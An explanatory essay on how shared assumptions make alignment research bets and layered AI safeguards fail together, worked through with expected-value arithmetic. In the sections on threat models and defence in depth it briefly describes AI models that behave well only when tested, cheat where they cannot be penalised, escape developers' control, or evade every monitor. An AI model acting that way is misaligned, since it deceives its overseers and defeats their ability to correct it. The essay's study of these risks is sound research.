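# Correlated failure when many alignment researchers take the same long-shot bet

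## What is a long-shot research bet, and why might an altruist ignore its risk?

AI alignment research studies how to align AI with human values so that it reliably does what people think it should do, a common definition given by Kim (2023) in *Alignment and Interpretability*. The aim covers future systems as well as present ones (*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, 2025), and this makes much of the work speculative. Researchers want methods that will hold for AI more capable than any human, but they have to develop them on weaker models, which may not fail in the same way. A capable model may also recognise that its developers are testing it and behave well for that reason, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it looks. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that, before AI becomes broadly superhuman, existing methods break down,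 meaning that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over.

A long-shot bet is a research project that will probably fail but would be very valuable if it succeeded. A current example is the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021 and returned to lead in August 2026. ARC's researchers want to explain mechanistically why a neural network behaves as it does, use the explanation to predict its behaviour in new situations, and use the prediction to train it better. This requires that good explanations of network behaviour exist, which Christiano thinks is very likely, and that finding them is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. This is the project's stand-alone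 chance of success, meaning the probability that it succeeds whatever other projects do. Counting smaller benefits too, he expects the next few years of work to lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, and he considers this an exceptional opportunity.

### Risk neutrality and the reasons people turn down gambles

Behind a judgement like Christiano's lies a rule for choosing under uncertainty. List the possible outcomes of an option, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results:

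EV = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₙVₙ

An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A risk-neutral person ranks options by expected value alone, with no penalty for uncertainty. 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* (Todd, 2021) gives the example of a 10% chance of saving 200 people, which beats a 90% chance of saving 10 because it saves 20 people in expectation rather than 9.

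Most people do not choose this way, for several distinct reasons that discussions of risk often conflate. One is diminishing returns to money. Todd observes that most people would take $10 million for certain over a 20% chance of $100 million, although the gamble is worth twice as much on average. They could make this choice without disliking risk at all. The tenth $10 million would improve their lives far less than the first, so the gamble is worth less to them in terms of what they care about.

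Dislike of uncertainty as such is something else. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, isolates it by measuring payoffs in whatever the person values: someone is risk-averse in this pure sense who still prefers the safe option when the gamble offers more of *that* on average. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* has a good example, a birdwatcher to whom the two hundredth species brings as much happiness as the first. One trip is certain to yield ten new species, and another has a 60% chance of yielding twenty and a 40% chance of yielding none. The second trip offers twelve on average, and many people would still take the first. Returns do not diminish here, so diminishing returns cannot explain the choice. Philosophers disagree about whether such a preference is rational. (Dislike of not knowing the odds, or ambiguity aversion, is a further attitude, and a relevant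 one in research, where nobody knows the odds with any precision.)

Researchers may also fear failure for personal reasons. Todd reports that people who come to 80,000 Hours for career advice often prefer feeling confident that they have done "some" good to having a small chance of doing far more. A failed project can also hurt a researcher's income, reputation or health. These harms don't directly lower the project's value to the world, but Todd thinks people should take them seriously, partly because someone ruined by one failure cannot try again. He advises people to build up savings and a backup plan before aiming high.

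### Shulman's argument

Carl Shulman made the case for altruistic risk-taking in *Salary or startup*, a January 2012 post for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. The post became a standard reference in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and *Calculator for Expected Utility of Founding a Startup* calls it "seminal". Its main character is Sam, a software engineer at Google who is tempted to leave and start a company.

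Shulman starts from the premise that the risky option pays more on average. He relies on a study by Robert Hall and Susan Woodward of thousands of American startups that had raised venture capital. In two thirds of these companies, the founders' shares ended up worth less than $1 million, while the top 2% of companies accounted for about half of founders' total gains. The average was still $9.2 million per founding team. A follow-up paper estimated the average at $5.8 million per founder, including salary, or roughly $1.4 million a year.

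His next premise is that a person's own consumption has steeply diminishing returns. Economists measure the steepness with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. At 0, an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however rich they are. At 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much from the next dollar, and at 2, a quarter as much. Hall and Woodward calculated the guaranteed sum that a founding team would value as much as the gamble of a startup. With a coefficient of 0, it is the full $9.2 million; with 1 it is $2.0 million, with 2 it is $0.9 million, and with 3 it is $0.6 million. Many startups never raise venture capital, which lowers the figure further. If Sam wants the money for himself, the startup may be worth about as much to him as his salary, so he has no strong reason to leave his job.

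But Sam also gives to charity, where Shulman holds that returns hardly diminish. Unlike a tenth Ferrari, which adds little to its owner's life, a tenth donation can vaccinate a tenth child, who benefits as much as the first did. Sam can therefore treat a gift of $1,000 as about as good as a 1 in 10 chance of giving $10,000. Shulman adds that this holds only if Sam's donations are too small, relative to the cause, to use up its best opportunities.

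Sam should therefore accept risks for his cause that he would refuse for himself. Shulman suggests that Sam stop giving $10,000 a year from his salary and plan instead to give away, for example, half of whatever the startup earns him above $10 million. Sam's own risk-adjusted spending can stay as good as before, and the expected amount for charity rises greatly.

Shulman's argument also needs the premise that an altruist should not mind uncertainty as such, which he does not argue for. Flat returns establish that the tenth vaccination is as good as the first, but the birdwatcher's two hundredth species was as good as the first too, and plenty of people would still choose the safe trip. Zhao argues for the premise in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. Suppose a disease has infected 1,000 people, and an official can either save 400 for certain or take a 50% chance of saving everyone.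 Many people would play safe, and Zhao grants that this seems permissible in a single case. Over a hundred such cases with independent results, however, always gambling has less than a 3% chance of saving fewer people than always playing safe, so all but the extraordinarily risk-averse would want officials to gamble as a policy. Zhao then argues that people should judge single decisions by the long series of decisions to which they belong. The argument depends mostly on this step, because a reader who thinks each decision should be judged on its own can accept the arithmetic about policies and still save the 400.

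### From earnings to research projects

Sam's gamble is over money. Applying the argument to research requires a measure of a research career on which returns are also constant, and Shulman's *High Impact Science* had proposed one in November 2011. Its example is Norman Borlaug, the agronomist whose wheat strains helped to end famine in much of South Asia. Others would eventually have made the same discoveries without Borlaug, so Shulman credits him with the number of years by which he sped them up. Malaria killed about 781,000 people in 2009. At that rate, a scientist whose work ends malaria a day sooner saves 2,139 lives, and one whose work ends it forty seconds sooner saves one. Each further day is worth as much as the last, so a 1 in 10 chance of a ten-day advance is worth as much as one day for certain. This is the same trade that Shulman offers Sam in dollars.

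Todd extends the advice to careers in general, including research. In research, as among startups, a few people produce a large share of the results, so most of the expected value of entering the field comes from the chance of doing extremely well. He adds that long shots tend to be neglected. An official who funds five promising projects in a row that fail may lose their job, and gets little reward if the sixth works, so public bodies and charities avoid such projects and leave them open to others. *Donating to high risk high reward charities* makes a similar point with an AI example, noting that even effective altruists tended to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, which could fairly reliably save a life for around $3,000, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works to prevent human extinction from AI.

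The argument is somewhat weaker for alignment research. Shulman had a record of what thousands of founders earned, but a researcher weighing up an alignment project must rely mostly on judgement, as Christiano does in his 10% estimate. Todd warns that options with a huge upside usually look worse on further investigation. He also limits the advice to projects that would at worst achieve little, and advises dropping any option that might do serious harm. Unlike malaria, alignment also has a deadline. Christiano's 10% is the chance of success before AI makes human researchers obsolete, and an answer that arrives after that would be too late to have any value.

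### Tomasik's qualification

Shulman's condition about the size of the cause matters a good deal. Tomasik (2013), in *When Should Altruists Be Financially Risk-Averse?*, agrees that donors to large charities that can readily expand should be roughly risk-neutral, but he recommends risk aversion for donors to small, new charities. The first donations determine whether a new organisation gets started, while later ones only enlarge it. The first few employees may also be much better than the next few. If the charity does research, its work may become less valuable over time because the researchers have already dealt with the most important questions. When only a handful of funders support such a charity, they should be cautious with their money because the charity depends on them having some to give. Caution matters less when there are many possible funders, because one or two of them will probably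 do well.

Tomasik also imagines two altruists who are each about to join a startup. Each startup has a 3% chance of success, a success pays the altruist $10 million, and money beyond the first $10 million is worth much less to their cause. If both join the same company, the cause has a 3% chance of getting at least $10 million. If they join separate companies that succeed or fail independently, that chance rises to 1 − 0.97², or about 5.9%. The expected amount of money is the same either way, but splitting up does more expected good. Tomasik concludes that they should split up unless they work unusually well together.

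It is unclear whether alignment counts as a large cause or a small one in this sense. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* claims that the second $100 million of AI safety research buys much less than the first, which would put the field nearer to Tomasik's new charities than to Shulman's vaccines. That claim is more an impression than a measurement, and it concerns the whole field's budget, which is vastly larger than one researcher's salary. A researcher considering only their own contribution can still argue that it is too small to run into diminishing returns.

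### Shared assumptions

Tomasik's two altruists can separate their gambles by choosing different industries. Researchers cannot always tell so easily whether their projects are separate, because two projects may depend on the same claim without either team testing it. A shared assumption is a claim that must be true for any of several projects to work. *Returning to ARC* contains material for an example of each main kind of shared assumption.

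A project's *paradigm* is the kind of AI system and the research methods it takes for granted. Many researchers study how the details of training affect a neural network's later behaviour because they expect powerful AI to consist of large neural networks trained roughly as they are today. Christiano made that guess in 2016 and thinks it describes 2026 well. If AI had developed differently, findings about training neural networks would have been of little use.

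A *threat model* is an account of how AI would come to cause serious harm. In one, developers penalise a model for cheating, and it learns to cheat where they cannot penalise it, eventually by escaping their control. Several teams might build tests that catch models cheating. But all of those tests would miss another possibility Christiano describes, an AI with long-term ambitions of its own that behaves impeccably in every test because it wants its developers to deploy it widely.

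A *theory of change* is the sequence of steps by which a research result is supposed to make the world safer. Researchers who try to detect misalignment expect a clear warning to lead developers to fix the problem or governments to regulate. Their projects all depend on someone having an adequate response ready, and Christiano doubts that this is guaranteed.

### Where the argument leaves a gap

Shulman asks whether Sam's donations are small relative to his cause, but not whether other donors' startups will fail in the same year as Sam's and for the same reason. Todd writes that if thousands of readers took on projects with a 10% chance of success, hundreds would succeed. That prediction is safe only if the projects succeed or fail more or less independently. He mentions correlated gambles in a parenthesis about altruists whose wealth depends on the stock market. Zhao states the condition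 and shows in a footnote why it matters. Suppose a bet wins $200 or loses $100 on a fair coin toss. Most people would accept a hundred of these bets if each had its own toss. But if one toss settles all hundred, the bets together win $20,000 or lose $10,000 with equal probability, and anyone who refused the single bet will refuse this as well.

For alignment researchers, a shared assumption plays the role of the single toss. If it turns out to be false, the projects that rely on it can all fail. This is correlated failure, in which projects fail together more often than they would if they were independent. It can't be seen from each project's chance of success alone. A researcher who wants to do the most good needs to know a project's marginal contribution, which is how much one more researcher on it raises the whole field's expected value. That depends on what everyone else is doing and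 whether their work would fail for the same reason. Christiano defends his own gamble by saying that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising as ARC, some of them would pay off. In the same post he calls current attempts to shape what models learn in training a promising set of bets, but "very correlated with one another", because none of them will work if capable models learn to seek their graders' approval however developers train them.

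## Does risk neutrality still hold when everyone's bets share an assumption?

Suppose 100 alignment researchers each work alone on a project that, taken by itself, has a 2% chance of success. Once any project works, every AI developer can use the result, and a second solution adds nothing. Real projects vary much more than this, but made-up numbers make it easier to see what a shared assumption changes.

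If the projects are independent, the field fails only when all 100 of them fail, and each fails with probability 0.98. So

P(field succeeds) = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

This is the long-shot advice at its best. Every single researcher will probably fail, and the field will probably succeed.

Now suppose that all 100 projects need the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being true. If it is false, every project fails. If it is true, each project has a 10% chance, independently of the rest. The stand-alone chance of each project is still 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so a researcher who looks only at their own project will see no difference. For the field the difference is large:

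P(field succeeds) = 0.2 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰) ≈ 20%

The expected number of successes is two whether the projects are independent or share the assumption. If they are independent, the field has about a 73% chance of getting one, two or three successes. If they share the assumption, it has an 80% chance of getting none and a 20% chance of getting roughly ten, all but one of them redundant.

### What the hundredth researcher adds

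Suppose 99 researchers have already chosen, and one more has to decide. The newcomer makes a difference only if their project succeeds and all the others fail, so

marginal contribution = P(this project succeeds) × P(all the others fail, given that this one succeeds)

If the projects are independent, the newcomer raises the field's chance of success by 0.02 × 0.98⁹⁹, or about 0.0027, which is roughly a quarter of a percentage point.

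When the projects share an assumption, the "given that" in the formula changes the result. If the newcomer's project works, the assumption must be true, so each of the other 99 projects also had a 10% chance. The chance that all 99 failed is 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003. The marginal contribution is therefore 0.02 × 0.9⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0000006, about 4,600 times smaller than in the independent field, although the project's own chance of success is the same.

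Suppose the newcomer instead takes a project that doesn't depend on the assumption and has only a 0.5% chance of working. The other 99 all fail about 80% of the time, so this project adds 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004 to the chance that at least one project succeeds. It is a quarter as likely to succeed as the popular project, but it adds nearly 7,000 times as much. Even a newcomer talented enough to be certain of success if the assumption were true would add only 0.2 × 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.000006, by taking the popular project.

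The popular project is still a good choice for the people who join it early. The first researcher adds the full 0.02, the second adds 0.018, and each later one adds 90% of what the one before added. With these numbers, the popular project is the better choice for the first fifteen people, and the sixteenth does slightly more good on the 0.5% project.

The size of the effect also depends on how doubtful the assumption is. In the table below, the stand-alone chance stays at 2%, and the last two columns give the hundredth researcher's marginal contribution on the popular project and the unrelated one.

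| Chance that the assumption is true | Each project's chance if it is true | Field's chance with all 100 on it | Hundredth researcher joins the crowd | Hundredth researcher takes the unrelated 0.5% project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 87% | 0.0027 | 0.0007 |
| 90% | 2.2% | 80% | 0.0022 | 0.0010 |
| 50% | 4% | 49% | 0.0004 | 0.0025 |
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 0.0000006 | 0.0040 |
| 2% | 100% | 2% | 0 | 0.0049 |

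If everyone depends on an assumption that is 90% likely to be true, the hundredth researcher should still join them. If the assumption is only 50% likely to be true, joining is about seven times worse than leaving. All research takes something for granted, so a shared assumption is a concern only when it could easily be false.

The 50% row also describes a field whose researchers share no technical assumption. Suppose they all estimate their chance of success at 2% by the same method, and nobody knows whether the method is sound. The true figure is equally likely to be 4% for everybody or zero. The arithmetic is the same, so a shared error of judgement can do as much damage as a shared technical premise. *Uncorrelated Bets*, a post about how the effective altruism movement chooses its causes, gives the example of donors who all rely on the charity evaluator GiveWell. Their donations are correlated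 even if the charities do quite different things, because a blind spot in GiveWell's approach would affect them all.

### Why risk aversion does not come into it

The sixteenth researcher raises the field's expected value by passing over a 2% chance of success for a 0.5% one. This isn't playing safe, because the researcher is only a quarter as likely to succeed and the field gives up no expected value in return for safety.

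There is a more general way to see this. In the example the field has two possible outcomes, success and failure. Call their values to some person u(S) and u(F), and let P be the field's chance of success. The person's expected utility is

u(F) + P × (u(S) − u(F))

As long as success is better than failure, expected utility depends only on P, the probability of success, and rises with it. A risk-averse person may prefer a certain middling result to a gamble between a good one and a bad one, but here there are only two outcomes, so there is no middling result to choose. A very cautious person and a risk-neutral one will therefore both want whatever makes success more likely.

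Some philosophers reject expected utility as the standard of rational choice. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, an article on whether donors should spread their gifts, considers the view that people may reasonably be risk-avoidant or ambiguity-averse. Risk-avoidance makes no difference here, since someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcome will also want it to be less likely, but ambiguity aversion might. A person who judges every option by its worst plausible odds could decide that an obscure project's chance might well be zero and choose the popular one, which has some chance even on a pessimistic estimate. Their dislike of unfamiliar odds would then lead them to the option that does less for the field in expectation.

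Risk neutrality still holds, but a risk-neutral researcher should maximise marginal contribution. A project's stand-alone chance of success is a good substitute only when the other projects' failures are independent of its own. The second factor in the formula is then the same whichever project the newcomer picks, so ranking projects by their stand-alone chances gives the right order. This is why the simple advice works for Shulman's startup founder, provided the founder's company and the other donors' incomes don't fail together.

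A similar correction applies to donors. A commenter on *Most donors get risk wrong* asks why anyone should keep a core of low-risk donations instead of giving everything to the opportunity with the highest expected value. The arithmetic above gives a small donor no reason to keep a low-risk core, but the donor must account for everyone else's grants when calculating expected value.

### When the goal is different

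Everything so far depends on one success being enough. Suppose instead that successes simply add up, as in Shulman's malaria example, where each further day gained is worth as much as the last. The expected total is then the sum of the individual expectations:

E(X₁ + X₂ + … + X₁₀₀) = E(X₁) + E(X₂) + … + E(X₁₀₀)

This equation holds whether or not the projects are correlated. The expected number of successes is two either way, and the hundredth researcher adds 0.02 expected successes by joining the others, compared with 0.005 by choosing a different project, so a risk-neutral researcher should join. Risk aversion does matter here, because the standard deviation of the number of successes is about 1.4 if the projects are independent and 4.2 if they share the assumption. Someone who dislikes that much variation might accept a lower expected total to avoid it.

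Most real goals probably lie between these two cases. A second solution to alignment would be worth something even after the first, if only because nobody could be sure that the first would work for AI more capable than any they had tested. Suppose each further success is worth a tenth of the first. The hundredth researcher then adds about 0.002 by joining the crowd and 0.0041 by taking the unrelated project, which is still better, but only by a factor of two. If each further success is worth more than about a fifth of the first, joining the crowd is better. The ratio of nearly 7,000 therefore depends on the assumption that further successes are worth nothing.

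Correlation can even help when a plan has two parts that must both succeed. Suppose one researcher has to find a way to explain a neural network's behaviour, and another has to find a way to use such explanations in training. Each has a 2% stand-alone chance. If their projects are independent, the plan works with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%. If both need the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being true, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding when it is, the plan works with probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2%, which is five times as high.

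The reason is the same one that meant the hundredth researcher added almost nothing. A success on one project is evidence that the shared assumption is true, which makes success on the other more likely. This makes the second project less valuable if it is a substitute for the first, but more valuable if both are needed for either to be useful. Sharing an assumption is therefore better for two steps of one plan, though worse for rival plans.

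The advantage fades as more people join, however. If 50 researchers work on each part and each part needs only one success, the plan has a 40% chance of succeeding with independent projects and a 20% chance with projects that share the assumption. With these figures, sharing the assumption helps only while each part has fewer than 28 people. Beyond that, each part is likely to succeed if the assumption is true, so the main risk is that the assumption is false.

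### The portfolio analogy

AI safety researchers have argued about diversification mostly by analogy with investment. In 2022 one group argued that a field should not choose its research the way an individual does. Each researcher can specialise in only so much, and there are many researchers, so it often makes sense for each to bet on the approach with the highest expected value. But if the whole field puts its resources into that approach and the approach fails, the field fails too. The group wrote that investors hold portfolios for this reason. They added that a field with varied bets doesn't need to settle its big disputes, such as whether AI will improve gradually or in a sudden leap, before getting to work.

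An interpretability researcher replied that the analogy is mistaken. Investors accept a lower expected return to reduce variance, but people in AI safety want to reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe as much as they can, whatever the variance. That depends on where each person is most productive, and on whether each additional person in a subfield adds more or less than the one before. The researcher expected returns to rise at first, because it is hard to do research alone, and to fall later, but thought it unclear when the fall would begin in a field so small compared with machine learning as a whole. On balance, the researcher still favoured a varied portfolio because of what the field would learn from it.

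The reply is right that a field that cares about the probability of catastrophe has no reason to diversify just to reduce variance, as an investor would. But the group's recommendation doesn't depend on reducing variance. In the example of the 100 researchers, spreading out raises the field's expected value, so diversifying is justified by the reply's own standard. Correlated failure is one reason returns diminish.

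It also helps answer the reply's open question of when returns start to fall. In the example, they fall from the second researcher onwards, and the size of machine learning as a field has little to do with it. How fast they fall depends on how likely each project is to work *if the assumption is true*. At 10%, each researcher adds 90% as much as the one before. If the problem were so hard that each project had only a 0.1% chance even with a true assumption, the hundredth researcher would still add 91% as much as the first. The field's chance of success would be 1.9%, compared with 2.0% for 100 independent projects with the same individual odds. Correlation does almost no harm in this case because two or more projects would rarely succeed together anyway. People who think alignment is extremely hard therefore have less reason to worry about crowding than people who think a few dozen good researchers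 would probably solve it if they started from the right premise.

Personal productivity survives the arithmetic too, within limits. If fifteen people are already on the popular project, joining them adds 0.0041 and leaving adds 0.0042, so a researcher who is even slightly better at the popular work should join. With 99 people already there, no plausible difference in skill would be enough. (There is also the possibility that a project needs several people before it can succeed at all, in which case one person leaving the crowd may achieve nothing.)

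The group's contrast between the individual and the system seems to hold only if "highest expected value" means the value of a bet considered alone. In that case, the right choice for one researcher is wrong for everybody. But if it means how much a bet adds to the field's chance of success, given the bets others have already made, then the best choice for the next researcher is also the best for the field.

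The group also argued that AI safety depends on many factors that multiply together, including the cost of a safe system and the safety culture of the laboratory that builds it, so ignoring all but the most important factor amounts to setting the rest to zero. This is a good argument for putting people on every necessary part. But like the example of the two-part goal, it gives no reason to want the parts to rest on different assumptions. It is separate from the argument for backing several rival approaches in case one fails.

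The group seems to have one of its qualifications backwards when it writes that diversifying works so long as the answers to the big open questions are not highly negatively correlated. If two assumptions are each 20% likely and 50 researchers rely on each, the field succeeds about 36% of the time when the assumptions are independent. It succeeds about 40% of the time when they are so negatively correlated that they can never both be true. When one success is enough, it helps most to pair a doubtful assumption with one that tends to be true when the first is false. In a discussion of *Uncorrelated Bets*, a contributor from Founders Pledge, which makes grants on behalf of entrepreneurs, describes applying this to climate philanthropy. Founders Pledge funds both faster decarbonisation and carbon removal, because each matters more if the other fails.

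### Does the case depend on compounding?

*Uncorrelated Bets* argues from the way investments grow, using two hypothetical stocks. Each year, the first has a 95% chance of multiplying an investor's money by ten and a 5% chance of wiping it out, while the second has an even chance of doubling the money or leaving it unchanged. The first is worth 9.5 times the stake on average and the second 1.5 times. But someone who puts everything into the first every year has only about a 0.6% chance of having any money left after a century, because a single bad year leaves nothing to reinvest. The post concludes that ranking bets by expected value treats results as if they add, when most of them multiply, and that a growing movement should therefore prefer uncorrelated bets.

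A commenter objects that the returns on most altruistic bets don't compound, because a donor who saves a life cannot reinvest it. On this view, the movement should take the bet with the highest expected value, except when a bet is meant to bring in more resources. Another commenter replies that talented people and a good reputation attract more of both, so a movement's resources still compound.

The dispute is partly irrelevant to alignment research. The 100 researchers choose once and nothing compounds, yet the shared assumption still cuts the field's chance of success from 87% to 20%. Correlation does this kind of harm whenever further successes are worth less than the first. The commenter's conclusion that correlated bets aren't bad in themselves is correct for a charity whose successes add up, but not for a field that needs only one solution.

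Even risk-neutral people have further reasons for variety when they consider the future. A third commenter describes two charities, one of which is better now while the other might prove better later. If the second is likely to close without support, it can make sense to fund it today so that it still exists when the evidence changes. Passing it over may also discourage people from founding similar charities. Tomasik likewise recommends that donors to small, new charities support several of them, in part because they will learn from the results. Similarly, if nobody works on a research approach, there will be no results to show whether it is promising, and nobody will have the experience to develop it if the popular assumption fails.

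### The small donor's mistake

A researcher might still object that one person's work is too small to run into diminishing returns, however many colleagues they have. Christiano (2013), in *Risk aversion and investment (for altruists)*, considered the same argument for a donor who invests money now to give away later. His first reaction, much like Shulman's, was that such a donor should be risk-neutral because one person's investments are tiny compared with those of all other philanthropists.

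He then noticed that this leaves out how most investors do well or badly at the same time. Christiano explains why they do by imagining two investors whose portfolios have the same average return but are not perfectly correlated. Each would gain by swapping half of their holdings for half of the other's, because the mixture fluctuates less. In an efficient market, people keep making such trades until everyone's risk resembles that of the whole market. So when a donor loses 10% in a bad year, the cause's other supporters will have lost about 10% too, however many donors the cause has. This affects the cause's funding because people who become 50% richer tend to give about 50% more, so if the average investor does 10% better, any given cause can expect about 10% more money.

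Here is an example of how this undoes the argument from smallness. Suppose a cause has $100 million, and its other donors' funds are equally likely to double or halve with the stock market. Suppose also that the good done by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total, so it halves if the total doubles. A small donor has $1,000.

- If the donor buys stocks, they end up with $2,000 when a dollar does half as much good, or $500 when it does twice as much. Either way the gift is worth what $1,000 would have been worth at the start.
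- If the donor keeps the money in cash, the gift is worth either half as much or twice as much as at the start, which averages out at $1,250 in starting dollars.
- If the donor takes a private gamble that also doubles or halves the money but has nothing to do with the market, the gift is worth about $1,560 on average.

In this example, stocks return 25% more than cash, but cash is still the better holding for the cause. The private gamble is exactly as risky as stocks but does over 50% more good. A holding's value to the cause depends on whether the donor will have money when others don't, just as the value of the hundredth researcher's project depends on whether it can succeed when the others fail.

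Christiano thinks altruists should still hold stocks, because returns to most causes diminish more slowly than in this example and stocks have historically paid much more than safer assets. He advises altruists to consider how their risk relates to everybody else's and not to worry about the ups and downs of their own portfolios.

*Against much financial risk tolerance*, a later essay, illustrates this with a billionaire who divides a fortune among 1,000 managers. If the right mixture for the whole fortune is 60% stocks and 40% bonds, and 999 managers have bought exactly that, the last should buy it too, rather than put everything into stocks because their share is only a thousandth. The essay accepts that small philanthropists should be unusually willing to bear the risks specific to a startup. But it argues that startups also tend to boom and collapse with the market, so donors without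 a startup should invest extra cautiously to balance those who have one. It cites 2022, when the crypto exchange FTX failed, cryptocurrencies crashed and technology shares fell steeply.

A reader of the essay replies that the correlation is weaker for people who give to the global poor. Much of what supports the rural poor comes from their own governments, foreign aid and subsistence farming, which provides about half the calories in rural Africa. These resources don't rise and fall each year with asset markets, although the reader thinks they probably do move with donors' wealth over several decades. This is a fair criticism of the correlation's size, but a weaker correlation still doesn't justify ignoring risk simply because a donor is small. The criticism also applies less to causes that rely on a few rich industries, and one complaint in the discussion of *Uncorrelated Bets* is that too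 much of effective altruism's money comes from technology and cryptocurrency.

### Where money and research differ

Christiano's argument is in some ways stronger for researchers than for investors, and in other ways harder to act on. Stocks pay investors more on average than bonds, partly to compensate for losing value when everyone else is losing too, and Christiano ends up recommending stocks because of this extra return. A research project doesn't become more likely to succeed because its failure would coincide with other people's. Colleagues may help one another, but that benefit comes from working together rather than from sharing a risk, and researchers can often have it without all depending on the same doubtful claim.

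The penalty for moving with the crowd can also be far greater. In the small-donor example, stocks did four fifths as much good as cash, because donated money still does some good when the cause has plenty. In the 100-researcher example, joining the crowd was thousands of times worse than leaving it, because a second solution was worth nothing. The penalty in alignment is probably somewhere in between, depending on how much people would gain from spare solutions, which nobody has measured.

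Investors can diversify more easily than alignment researchers can. Anyone can buy a fund that holds a little of everything, and decades of prices show which assets tend to fall together. Researchers can't swap half of their project for half of a colleague's, and a person who divided their week among twenty approaches would make no real progress on any of them, so diversification has to come from different people doing different things. Researchers also have no price history to show which projects would fail together. The claims that alignment projects rest on will turn out true or false only once. Until then, researchers have to find the shared ones by reading the arguments for each project and asking what would make it fail.

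## Which assumptions do different alignment approaches share?

Safety researchers were listing such claims well before today's large language models. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that since nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, different teams should work from different assumptions, so that at least some of the assumptions would be right. She then described how existing groups' assumptions differed.

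Researchers disagreed about how closely future AI would resemble the systems of 2017. If it used similar algorithms, it would have similar but more severe safety problems, and researchers could learn something about it by testing existing systems. Those who doubted the resemblance had more reason to work out safety properties from first principles or to look for a safer design. Krakovna had the impression that researchers in industry expected more similarity than those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

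Groups also disagreed about how to tell an AI what people want, with proposals ranging from explicit ethical rules to abstract procedures by which an AI would work out people's values. A related choice was whether to define a concept directly or have the AI learn it from data. One team had tried to define an AI's impact on the world using about 20 billion variables, while another had used human feedback to teach an AI to do a backflip. Krakovna wanted people to try both. She thought direct definitions were unlikely to work alone but could show what the learning was supposed to approximate.

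The last difference Krakovna described was modularity, meaning whether an AI is one system trained as a whole or many separately trained parts. With separate parts, developers can limit what each one can do and use some to check others. She thought too few people were exploring this approach. She also valued MIRI's controversial research because no other group shared its combination of assumptions. This is close to judging the research by its marginal contribution.

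### Which differences remain

Much of the field now works on the assumption that powerful AI will be similar to today's systems. Shah, Irpan and colleagues, including Krakovna, set out Google DeepMind's safety plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They concentrate on methods that developers can easily add to current training, partly because they think powerful AI could arrive by 2030. Some researchers still want to build a different kind of AI, so approaches still differ on this assumption, though less than they used to.

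The choice between specification and learning no longer divides groups as clearly as it did, because a common training method combines the two. Developers write down principles, and an AI learns from feedback based on them. Developers have also partly returned to modularity by using separate systems to monitor a model, although the model itself is usually one large network.

Groups also differ over what alignment is for. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several ideals, including avoiding an AI takeover, social judiciousness and reliability at tasks. Some work, such as filtering a model's training data, serves more than one of these ideals. But an audit for demographic bias does little for someone mainly worried about a takeover. This kind of variety doesn't protect against correlated failure, because good work on bias won't make up for it if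 all the work on preventing a takeover fails.

Projects with the same aim but quite different methods can share many assumptions. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) covers a training method in which developers prompt a model to misbehave mildly so that it doesn't learn to misbehave in general. The method's listed assumptions include that progress is generally smooth, that models don't develop separate goals of their own during training, that deceiving people without practice is hard, and that training a model to do what developers want will also stop it doing what they don't want. The entry on steering, *Inference-time* (2025), has almost the same list word for word, although steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs and involves no training. The reviewers probably wrote one list for a whole class of methods, so the match reflects their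 judgement about the class rather than two separate findings.

### Defence in depth

Shared assumptions matter even more if developers plan to rely on several techniques at once. Safety engineers call this strategy defence in depth: they use several protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. Nuclear plants, for example, have surveillance systems and emergency plans as well as reliable reactors. Safety engineers often picture the protections as slices of Swiss cheese. Each hole is a condition in which one protection fails, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

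Google DeepMind's plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train an aligned model, then use monitoring and access controls to prevent severe harm if training fails.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the appeal with some arithmetic. A single technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time are much worse individually, but if they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is

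0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is still 10%, and the last nine techniques add nothing.

Real protections are likely to be somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 5% chance of some common cause that defeats all ten, such as a model that can recognise and evade every one of them. Each protection should still fail 10% of the time overall, so its chance of failing when the common cause is absent, q, must satisfy

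0.05 + 0.95q = 0.1

which gives q ≈ 5.3%. The chance that all ten fail is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053¹⁰ ≈ 5%

This is 500 million times the figure for independent protections, although testing any one protection would show the same failure rate as before. Nearly all the benefit of adding protections comes from the second, which reduces the risk from 10% to about 5.3%. The other eight together remove less than 0.3 percentage points. Even a common cause with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring would raise the risk of joint failure to about one in a thousand, or ten million times the independent figure.

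An eleventh protection that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would halve the 5%, while one that is perfect except against the common cause would barely reduce it. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques that fail for different reasons over techniques that fail less often.

Developers could not confirm the one-in-ten-billion figure by testing, because they would expect only one joint failure in ten billion trials. Butler and Finelli of NASA made this point about aircraft-grade reliability in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates, and that the arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

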